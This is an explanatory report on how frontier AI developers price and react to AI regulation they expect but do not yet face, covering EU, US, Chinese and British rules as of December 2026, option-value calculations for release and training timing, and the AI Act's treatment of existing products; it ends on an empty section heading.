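# How AI developers act on regulation they expect but do not yet face

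## What do frontier developers decide, and which rules do they expect?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Two years or more can pass between the first orders for computer chips and customers using the finished model, and in that time governments may adopt new duties, soften old ones or postpone them. A developer therefore plans around expected rules as well as present ones. An expected rule is a legal duty or ban that the developer thinks may come but that does not yet bind it, such as one in a bill still in committee or in a law that has passed but not yet taken effect. If such a rule changes a company's behaviour before it applies, the change is called an anticipation effect.

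How much an expected rule can affect a company depends on what the company can still change when it starts to expect the rule. By then it made some of its decisions years ago, but it can make others as late as the morning of the release.

### From the chip order to the release

A frontier developer, or the cloud company it rents from, first commits to chips, buildings and power, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. A frontier model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that take roughly one to three years to build, and a new grid connection can take longer still. Cancelling is expensive, but if a new law made a planned model unattractive, the company could train a different one on the same chips, use them to serve existing customers or rent them out.

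The training run comes next and usually lasts months. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, until it predicts its training data well. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it prefers, then shape the model's behaviour. A company can stop a run on any day, but it cannot recover the chip time, and it cannot change the training data without starting over. A firm can gain by postponing an expensive, irreversible step until it knows more, and economists call this gain the "option value of waiting". For a developer unsure about a coming rule, that value is high just before the run starts, although idle chips and rivals who do not wait reduce it.

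Staff usually get a new model before customers do. Internal use means a developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not it later releases the model. It can begin during training. The company can end internal use in an afternoon, but it will keep the code the model has written and the research the model has sped up. Testing overlaps with internal use and typically takes weeks. Employees, and sometimes outside evaluators, examine what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The testing plan is the easiest plan in the sequence to change late.

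A company that runs a model on its own computers can decide country by country whether to release it. EU law calls first making a model available in the Union "placing on the market", and this triggers most of the AI Act's duties for models. A company can also withdraw from a country, but it loses more by doing so when more users, customers and products there already depend on the model. Making a separate version for each country is not always practical. According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI providers by the law firm Slaughter and May, some ways of complying have to be built into the model itself, and serving a different model in each region often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power. A rule about European sales can therefore constrain a training run many months earlier.

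The last decision is whether to publish the model's weights, the parameters that anyone can download if they are open. The developer can put this decision off, but it cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

### Which kinds of rule affect which steps

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or report what it does. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the clearest case for frontier models. It uses a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach that figure in about 29 days. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with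 revenues above $500 million in the preceding year.

These duties begin well before release. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run intended to use that much computation. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A transparency report is due by the time the company deploys the model, and giving outside evaluators access does not count as deployment.

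For companies that already publish such documents, the added burden is probably small. Anthropic described its SB 53 framework as largely an evolution of practices it had followed since 2023, and the California legislature noted in the statute that the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill, so it had some interest in presenting the requirements as achievable. Companies may adopt voluntary standards like these to prevent, soften or shape a law, which is called pre-emptive self-regulation, but they can also have other reasons.

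Testing rules affect the weeks before release, and sometimes the design of the model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Its provider must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Slaughter and May note that the Act generally leaves the testing to the provider. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that under a 2026 American executive order, developers may volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Officials use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify, so a developer can hardly estimate its score in advance, although it can estimate its training computation before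 a run begins.

Licensing goes further, because a company must get permission before it trains or releases a model. No rule in force in the United States or the EU requires that for frontier models, and the American order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest in form. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid its share of the regulator's costs. The developer renews the statement every two years, and no official has to approve the model.

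When a court decides whether a developer is liable for harm, it looks back at how the company trained, tested and released the model. Under a liability statute adopted in 2028, a developer's liability for later harm could therefore depend on how it tested the model in 2026. Legislators have been cautious about liability. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, and it leaves a developer free to argue that someone else caused the harm.

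Export controls determine which chips, weights and technical services may cross a border. They affect what hardware a company can buy and where it can offer the model.

A ban may be narrow or sweeping. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards. It applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it to generate such material, but the preamble leaves providers free to develop the underlying technical capability. A developer can comply with this kind of ban by adding filters and refusal training late in development. A ban on training beyond some level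 of capability, such as the ban on superintelligence proposed in the US Congress, would affect decisions as early as chip orders.

### The rules as of December 2026

Developers in the United States have to forecast both what the rules will be and who may make them. The president issued an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, after a proposed moratorium on them failed in Congress (Arroyo, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and claims by federal agencies. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) stresses that the state laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule two weeks later. A frontier model bill also passed in Illinois in 2026, according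 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its frontier provisions led to a separate bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary by Trahan's office, the bill would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on such risks. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. A developer that expects federal rules must therefore judge whether the next Congress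 will take up the same text.

China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, so the draft already has some practical effect.

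Britain has no AI bill, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before domestic legislation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. The EU fines come from Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act.

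| Rule | Status | Scope or threshold | Dates | Maximum fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | Models on the EU market; further duties above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from 2 Aug 2025; enforcement from 2 Aug 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU ban on AI for non-consensual intimate and child abuse material | In force | AI systems, as described above | From 2 Dec 2026 | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35m, whichever is higher | European Parliament and Council |
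| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Adopted, not yet applying | Sensitive uses; AI in regulated products | 2 Dec 2027; 2 Aug 2028 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | European Parliament and Council |
| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500m revenue | From 1 Jan 2026 | $1m per violation | AGORA; California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Adopted, not yet applying | Same thresholds as SB 53 | From 1 Jan 2027 | $1m, then $3m per further violation | New York State Senate |
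| US order against state AI laws | In force; directs federal agencies | State AI laws | 11 Dec 2025 | None | ZwillGen |
| US order on access before release | In force; voluntary for developers | Models above a classified cyber benchmark | June 2026 | None | Taft |
| Great American AI Act | Only proposed | Would override state AI laws for three years | Draft of 4 June 2026 | No figure settled | Roll Call |
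| FRONTIER Act | Only proposed | Frontier models; emergency orders | Introduced 23 July 2026 | $10m per violation per day, under the emergency powers | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| China's export controls | Only proposed; interim registration | 23 AI technologies | Draft of 16 Oct 2026 | No figure settled | AsiaOne; ChinaTalk |
| Britain's international agreement | Only proposed | Human control, disclosure, independent checks | G20 presidency in 2027 | None | UK Prime Minister's Office |

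The fines differ by orders of magnitude. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, while a single violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. A regulator that can keep a model off the market can cost the developer far more than a fine.

Geographical scope matters almost as much as the thresholds. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. These clauses limit how much a company can gain from jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to train, incorporate or sell based on local rules.

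Every new rule also needs a cut-off date, which determines whether a model falls under the old law or the new one. Legislators may fully or partly exempt existing models (grandfathering) or make the weaker concession of giving them extra time to comply (a grace period). For instance, general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Adopted law moves too

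The high-risk duties in the AI Act show how much a law can change after it is passed. They apply to AI systems in sensitive uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). They affect a frontier developer when it sells such a system or when its customers build one on its model. The duties for these uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the start until technical standards were available, by at most 16 months. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead. Their amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

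A company that needed nine months to comply would have had to start at the beginning of November 2025, about two weeks before the Commission published its proposal. If it started then, it would have paid for work that the law would not require for another 16 months. If it waited, it would have been betting for most of a year that Parliament and the Council would finish before August. Had they finished a week later than they did, the duties would have applied as first written.

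The new date is also uncertain. EU legislators said the postponement was needed because technical standards and national authorities' arrangements for checking compliance were late. Slaughter and May found in September 2026 that the standards had still not appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the postponement only gave the EU more time. A second postponement is conceivable, but it would require another amending law.

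The amendment delayed the high-risk duties but not the whole Act. The duties for general-purpose models kept their date, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. The amendment also added the ban on intimate-image systems, which began to apply about four months after the amendment entered into force.

New York also amended its law before it applied. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and an amendment followed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, so a company that had budgeted on the June 2025 text would have overstated its largest fine tenfold. The amendment also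 replaced the computation test for large developers with a revenue test and moved enforcement to January 2027.

The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update its definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider how well a company can tell, before training begins, whether the law will cover it. A developer that starts a training run in December 2026 for release in late 2027 can plan its own computation closely, but it has to guess which threshold will apply at release.

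## How can a developer put a price on a rule that does not exist yet?

A developer with a finished model to release or a training run to start can put a monetary value on its guesses about future law. It needs four estimates: the chance that a rule arrives in a given period, what the rule would cost, how much of that cost would not apply to an existing model, and what the company would lose to rivals by waiting. These estimates are rough, but they are enough to show that some much-discussed rules should hardly affect a release date, while others could shift it by months.

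### Three more months of testing

Suppose a company has finished a model and could test it for another three months. The delay would cost it $1.0bn in lost margin (sales minus the cost of serving customers). Lawmakers are discussing a rule that would cost the company $2bn, but it would avoid 90% of that if the model were on the market before a cut-off date. The company thinks the rule arrives at a rate of 0.8 a year, where "arrives" means that the cut-off date passes.

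A rate of 0.8 a year is not an 80% chance within a year. It means that over any short stretch of time, if the rule has not arrived yet, the chance of its arriving is 0.8 times the length of that stretch in years. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each stretch without the rule, and subtracting the result from one, gives the chance *p* that it arrives within *t* years:

p = 1 − e^(−0.8t)

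That comes to 55% for a year and 18% for three months. If *s* is the share of the cost that an existing model escapes and *C* is the cost, the expected saving from releasing now is

p × s × C = 0.18 × 0.9 × $2bn = $0.33bn

The gain from releasing now instead of testing further therefore rises from $1.0bn to $1.33bn. The company weighs this against what the extra testing would save it by preventing accidents, lawsuits and withdrawals.

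The calculation includes only the chance that the rule arrives during the three months. If it arrives a year from now, the model will be exempt whether or not the company tests it, because the company will already have released it. So a company can be almost certain that regulation is coming and still gain little by hurrying.

The result depends heavily on the compliance cost and the date. If compliance costs $20m, the rule adds about $3m to the case for releasing now, which is trivial beside $1.0bn. If it costs the original $2bn and the cut-off date is known to fall within the three months, *p* is 1 and the rule adds $1.8bn, more than the lost margin. If the known date falls a week after testing ends, the rule adds nothing.

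An expected rule also changes only close decisions. In the example, it matters only to a company that values the extra testing at between $1.0bn and $1.33bn. A company below that range releases now with or without the rule, and one above it tests either way. With a $20m compliance cost, the range would be only $3m wide.

### Where the estimates come from

A constant rate suits rules that could come in any week, such as an emergency order, a court ruling or a regulator's decision to lower a compute threshold. Most statutes follow a calendar, and companies know the dates months or years ahead but not whether they will hold. If a company thinks a cut-off date inside its testing period has a 40% chance of holding, it can replace the 18% with 40%, and the rule in the example then adds $0.72bn.

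The share of the cost that an existing model avoids depends on how the rule is drafted. A grace period saves less than an exemption, because the company still pays in the end. The EU gave general-purpose models already on its market two extra years. At a 10% discount rate, postponing a one-off $2bn bill by that long saves about 17% of it. In the example, early release would then be worth $63m instead of $330m. But if the company retires the model before the two years are up, the grace period works as a full exemption for that model. Releasing a model early does not avoid duties that apply to the company itself, such as SB 53's requirement to publish a risk framework.

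The loss from delay is easy to exaggerate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, cites press reports that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.5bn and its gross margin at 40%. On those figures, the whole company made an average gross margin of $0.45bn a quarter, so the $1.0bn in the example fits a considerably larger business. A delay also forfeits only what the new model would earn beyond the old one. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's model, the lab loses a lot by finishing late if completion frees research chips that can serve customers at once, and much less if those chips can't be used that way. For a company that would lose only $0.2bn by waiting three months, the $0.33bn from the expected rule would be a bigger reason to hurry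 than the delay itself.

### What compliance costs, on published estimates

The most relevant estimate for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the strictest text then under negotiation, the European Parliament's draft article on foundation models. It estimated that compliance would cost roughly €1.4m for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or 0.07% of a total investment of about €2bn. This covers about five extra staff for a little over five months of internal evaluation (€644,000), outside evaluations (€410,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the share was 1.34%, because much of the cost is fixed.

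The Future Society used the result to argue for stricter rules, and called its calculations back-of-the-envelope. Some of its assumptions push the figure up, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation that the company has to repeat. But it counted only staff time, fees and paperwork, and left out any sales lost while the company waits for the evaluation results.

Some estimates for AI systems in general give much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the AI Act, cites estimates of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both and traces the 17% to a study from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. For a frontier developer investing €2bn, a fixed €400,000 would be 0.02% of the investment, whereas 17% would be €340m. The Future Society's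 breakdown supports treating the cost as fixed, since documentation does not grow in proportion to the computation a model uses.

American estimates are no larger. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on large computing clusters. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there are 15. The Computer and Communications Industry Association replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work (CCIA (2024)). *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart (2025)) compared the official estimate with others. One technology executive expected $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first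 year.

Chatbot role-play is weak evidence, and official estimates also deserve little trust. Rinehart cites a federal audit of 200 official estimates, which found that one understated the burden by as much as $270m and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours. The dispute hardly matters for a frontier developer, because 1,140 hours cost about $115,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists used for lawyers.

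The next table applies these estimates to the release example. It keeps the 18% chance and makes the generous assumption that every rule exempts existing models from 90% of the cost.

| Estimate | Cost to one company | Added to the case for releasing now | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, official hours at a lawyer's wage | $34,000 a year | $5,500 | Federal Register; Rinehart |
| US reporting rule, executive's upper figure | $815,500 a year | $133,000 | Rinehart |
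| EU AI Act, one AI system, upper figure | €400,000 | €65,000 | *Red Teaming AI Policy* |
| European Parliament's draft, one model at 10²⁶ operations | €1.4m | €230,000 | The Future Society |
| 17% overhead, applied to a $2bn model | $340m | $55m | *Red Teaming AI Policy* |
| Compliance cost in the example | $2bn | $0.33bn | Illustrative |

Apart from the doubtful 17%, every published figure is less than a thousandth of $2bn, so saving €230,000 would not justify rushing out a frontier model.

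A rule can still cost billions if it makes the company wait. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates paperwork from the cost of re-engineering a product and from opportunity cost, the return a company would have earned by using its resources differently. In one of its examples, from American environmental law, an environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2m to prepare but took an average of 1,675 days to complete. For a developer that loses $1.0bn in three months, each day of delay costs $11m, so a rule that holds up a release by two days costs more than $20m of paperwork would. Thirty days cost $0.33bn, and six months cost the $2bn in the example. If the 30 days of government access in the American order of 2026 became compulsory, the cost would depend mostly on whether the developer could run its own tests at the same time.

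Companies in heavily regulated industries do spend such sums on compliance, even without delays. O'Keefe and Frazier quote an estimate by the bank HSBC that it spent $750m to $800m a year complying with rules against financial crime, or $2bn in under three years. They also cite studies estimating that nuclear-grade concrete costs 23% more than ordinary concrete, and nuclear-grade steel 41% more than ordinary steel. If regulators ever held AI models to comparable standards of proof, the low estimates above would be a poor guide to the cost.

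Outside reviews could add to the cost of a rule. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the costs as reviewers' fees, managers' and lawyers' time, and the risk that sensitive information leaks, but gives no total. A leak of model weights would cost far more than the fees.

A developer should count as the cost of an expected rule only the cost of work it would not do anyway. For example, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, satisfies SB 53's reporting duty if it already contains the required information.

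Fines need the same care, because a company pays them only if it breaks the rule. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, based its penalties on the cost of training compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives them as 10% of that cost for a first violation after harm has occurred, and 30% for later ones. For a run with $2bn of compute, the penalties would be $200m and $600m, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1m.

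Liability payments are limited in a different way, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists this among the distortions that weaken a firm's incentive to take care. A 1% chance of causing $200bn of harm has an expected cost of $2bn to society, but only $0.4bn to a company with $40bn in assets.

### Strict rules are less likely than mild ones

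A developer will overprice a future rule if it multiplies the chance that some rule arrives by the cost of the strictest proposal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law. For example, SB 1047 failed, but its milder successor, SB 53, became law.

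Suppose the rate of 0.8 a year in the release example is the sum of 0.05 for a strict rule that would cost $2bn and 0.75 for a mild one that would cost $20m. The chance that one of them arrives within three months is still 18%, but the expected cost of whichever comes first is $144m, and the expected saving from releasing now falls from $330m to $23m. Nearly all of that saving comes from the strict rule, so a developer's view of one unlikely bill can affect the result more than everything it knows about the likelier ones.

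Compliance costs may also fall with time. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the evaluation, monitoring and reporting that AI laws demand, and suggest that legislators could write a rule to take effect only once automation has made compliance cheap. A developer that expected such a trigger would have little to gain from complying early. However, automation cannot shorten a statutory waiting period, which is the expensive part for a frontier developer.

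### Waiting for the answer before a training run

The discussion so far has covered models that already exist. Before a training run, the company has not yet spent the money, and an expected rule can make it valuable to delay spending it.

In a second illustrative case, a run costs $2bn and will be worth $5bn if the law allows the model. There is a 30% chance that the law will bar the model, which would make the run worthless, and the company will know in a year. The cost is realistic. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports projections of $1bn to $3bn per frontier model for late 2027.

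If the company trains now, it pays the $2bn whatever happens:

0.7 × $5bn − $2bn = $1.5bn

If it waits, it pays only when the answer is favourable. But rivals will have taken part of the market, and the profit comes a year later, so the company discounts it by 10%. With 30% of the value lost to rivals, waiting is worth

0.7 × ($3.5bn − $2bn) ÷ 1.1 = $0.95bn

With only 10% lost, it is worth

0.7 × ($4.5bn − $2bn) ÷ 1.1 = $1.59bn

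The company should train now in the first case and wait in the second. The break-even lies at a loss of about 13%.

This is the option value of waiting, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out for investment in general in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). According to the summary of the theory in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm should generally demand more than a positive net value before it commits to an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff. Training now has a positive value of $1.5bn, which would justify going ahead on an ordinary calculation but may not be enough under this theory.

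The break-even loss has a simple formula. With *I* for the cost of the run, *V* for its value if allowed, *q* for the chance of a bar and *r* for the discount rate over the waiting time, it is

(I ÷ V) × (q + r) ÷ (1 − q) − r

The company waits if it expects to lose less than this to rivals. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Break-even loss to rivals |
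|---|---|
| As in the example | 13% |
| Chance of a bar is 50% | 38% |
| Chance of a bar is 10% | Below zero: train now in any case |
| Answer comes in three months | 16% |
| Run is worth $10bn if allowed | 1.4% |
| Barred model still earns $1bn elsewhere | 3.4% |

Waiting makes sense only in fairly narrow conditions. If the chance of a bar is below 12%, the company should train at once, even if waiting would lose it nothing to rivals. Waiting is also almost never worthwhile if the run would be very profitable, or if the company could still use the result internally or sell it abroad. Part of the $2bn avoidable cost usually pays for chips the company already owns, and leaving those idle saves nothing. Cutting the avoidable cost to $1bn for this reason would have the same effect on the break-even as doubling the value.

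A short wait is the most plausible. The break-even is slightly higher for three months (16%) than for a year (13%), and rivals can take much less in three months. A developer might well delay a run until a vote next month, but very few would delay it for a legislature that may or may not act next year.

A developer can also take a cheaper step between training and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a paper about companies that adopt AI, describes a third option, a pilot, in which the firm spends a limited sum to learn and keeps the right to abandon the project. For a developer, this could be a smaller run that tests the data and methods. If a pilot reduced the loss to rivals from 30% to 10%, the company could pay up to $0.09bn for it and still do better than by training now. The paper repeats a caution from earlier work that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the firm has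 a limited downside and a genuine choice later. A company that has already promised the finished model to customers and investors may not have that choice.

Governments influence this by how early they settle the law. *Providing Certainty* (2026), a theoretical paper on policy and the timing of investment, cites several empirical studies in which greater certainty about fiscal, trade or environmental policy encouraged investment. It adds that a government that has committed itself responds less well to what it learns later. This drawback is probably large for AI, because its capabilities change within months.

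### When an expected rule changes behaviour, and how

The prospect of a rule gives the company in the release example a reason to hurry and the company in the training example a reason to wait, because the two rules treat what already exists differently. If the bar in the training example exempted every model trained before the cut-off date, that company would have a reason to start immediately. Training now would be worth $3bn, because the company would keep the full $5bn in every case, while waiting would be worth at most $1.9bn.

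An expected rule speeds a developer up when it would exempt existing models from most of a large cost, the cut-off date is near, and the developer can still qualify a model for the exemption in time. A company with idle chips can qualify in a day if the law only requires training to have started by the cut-off. If the law goes by release date, the company has to release the model by then, and finishing training is not enough.

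A developer slows down when the rule could make what it is about to buy worthless, most of the spending can still be avoided, and the rule will be decided soon. It also has to believe that rivals will not use the delay to get ahead. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. Researchers analyze this problem with formal models of races between developers.

A developer can make a similar comparison for safety spending. Suppose a safeguard costs $30m to build in during training and $100m to add later, and there is an 80% chance that a rule will require it during the model's life. Leaving it out has an expected cost of $80m, so the company builds it in now, as it would at any chance above 30%. But if an exemption for existing models cuts the later cost by 90%, the expected cost of leaving the safeguard out falls to $8m, and the company has no financial reason to build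 it in now. Generous exemptions therefore weaken the incentive to prepare. This calculation leaves out customers, reputation and the harm the safeguard prevents, which formal models of safety investment include.

Lobbying pays when the change it makes to a rule's chance, cost or date is worth more than the campaign costs. If a campaign lowers the arrival rate from 0.8 to 0.6 a year, the chance of the rule arriving within a year falls from 55% to 45%. That reduction is worth about $0.2bn to a company whose next model would bear the full $2bn cost, and $2m if the rule would cost $20m. Delaying a one-off cost of $2bn by 16 months also saves about $0.24bn at a 10% discount rate. Rivals get the same relief without paying for the campaign, which is a reason to lobby through trade associations or to ask for clauses that help one company more than the others. A developer that already meets a proposed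 standard may even gain from supporting it.

Companies can also look for ways around a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs tempt firms to circumvent the AI Act's requirements, while heavy fines push them to respect its letter. Together, it argues, these pressures favour arrangements that are formally legal but defeat the Act's purpose. A developer can assess such an arrangement in the same way, by comparing its cost with the cost of complying.

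### What would show that a developer acted on an expected rule

A company's decision to rush or hold back a model is evidence of an anticipation effect only if the law's timetable explains it better than anything else does.

If a developer is acting on a rule it expects, its behaviour should change when legal news changes the odds, as with a surprising vote, a veto, or a leaked draft that moves the cut-off date. Reactions on the day a long-expected rule takes effect are ordinary compliance. Expected news is not informative, because companies will have adjusted beforehand. The test also works only for steps that a company can change that quickly, such as a release but not the opening of a data centre.

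If developers are only moving releases forward to beat a cut-off date, releases should bunch just before it and thin out afterwards. If releases stay high after the date, something else is probably driving them. The bunching should also be strongest among models whose developers gain most from releasing early, such as models just above a compute threshold. But few models are released each month, so bunching is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose frontier developers release four models in an average month and seven in the month before a cut-off. If releases occurred independently at the usual rate, about 11% of months would still have seven or more. The month before the cut-off would need nine releases to bring that chance below 5%.

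Comparing countries controls for causes that affect all of them, such as a new generation of chips. If a European rule is responsible, release dates in Europe should move relative to those in countries without the rule. This test can miss a real effect, because a company that launches worldwide on one day may bring the whole launch forward in response to the European rule, leaving no gap between countries. Comparing companies on either side of SB 53's $500m revenue line helps, since they share a market and a news cycle but only those above the line face the heavier duties. The two groups also differ in size, so the comparison should be of how each group's behaviour changed, not of how fast each releases.

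Even after these comparisons, something other than the expected rule could explain a change in a release date. A rival's launch, a shortage of chips, a failed safety test, a funding round or a law already in force can each move a release by weeks, and several may occur in the same month as a vote. Planning documents from before the legal news are the best evidence, because they show when the company meant to release. Public explanations are less reliable, because a company may blame a bill for a delay to strengthen the case against it or to avoid admitting technical problems.

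Pricing the rule also helps test claims about why a developer acted. If someone claims that a developer gave up three months of testing, which it valued more than $1.0bn in sales, to avoid a €1.4m compliance bill, they have to explain what else was at stake. The company may have feared a six-month review, for instance, or expected the rule to grow stricter, but the evidence should show that it believed this at the time.

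## What does a developer gain by acting before a rule applies?

A developer that releases a model or starts building a data centre before a rule applies may gain legal protection, political protection or both. Lawmakers provide legal protection when they write the rule to exempt what already exists or give it more time to comply. Political protection comes from people who would lose something if the government enforced the rule and who may persuade it not to.

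In the release example, legal protection determines s, the share of a rule's cost that does not apply to an existing model. Political protection lowers the chance that a government will adopt or enforce a costly rule. A company can look up its legal protection in a statute but can only guess at its political protection.

### What the AI Act concedes to existing products

Article 111 of the AI Act covers products that were on the EU market before the Act's duties began. It distinguishes between models and systems. A system is a finished product, such as a CV-screening tool, that combines a model with other parts like a user interface.

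Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 get only the two-year grace period, and from 2 August 2027 they have nearly the same duties as other providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must publish a summary of each older model's training data by the 2027 deadline, but even then may omit information that is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they state and justify the gaps. A developer that kept poor records in 2023 can therefore still benefit somewhat from having released its model early.

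The Act applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off date. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030; for systems sold to private customers, the exemption has no end date. European Union legislators call this exemption a "grace period" in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, but it is effectively grandfathering.

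The Digital Omnibus also moved the cut-off dates. The original Article 111 used 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The final text uses the day the postponed duties start, in December 2027 or August 2028, which gives companies another 16 or 24 months to launch a system that will be exempt. Under the original text, a company that first sold a CV-screening tool in March 2027 would have had to comply from the day of the sale. Now it never has to comply unless it redesigns the tool.

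According to the preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the cut-off can keep selling it afterwards without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A software developer may therefore need only one early customer to qualify.

Keeping the exemption is harder, because software vendors change their products constantly. The preamble says both that the design must remain "unchanged" and that a "significant change" triggers full compliance, so the status of small changes is unclear. If the vendor of the CV-screening tool replaced its model with a newer one, a regulator could well call that significant. That risk would give the vendor a reason to ask the developer to keep the old model running, much as American power companies had a reason to keep running old plants that were exempt from air-pollution law.

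Legislators gave developers of existing systems that generate text, images, audio or video only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output as artificial. The Commission had proposed six months.

Early release gives no protection against the Act's bans, potentially the most expensive kind of rule for a developer. The European Commission states that the rules on prohibited practices apply to every AI system, whenever it came onto the market. The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images therefore covered old and new systems from the same day.

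The table shows Article 111 as it now stands.

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | Protection | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Two more years | 2 Aug 2027 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses | 2 Dec 2027 (originally 2 Aug 2026) | Exemption | A significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 Aug 2028 (originally 2 Aug 2026) | Exemption | A significant design change |
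| High-risk systems for public authorities | As above, by type | Exemption for a limited time | A significant design change, or 2 Aug 2030 |
| Systems that generate synthetic content | 2 Aug 2026 | Four more months to mark output | 2 Dec 2026 |
| Systems that fall under a ban | None | None | Not applicable |

### When an update counts as a new model

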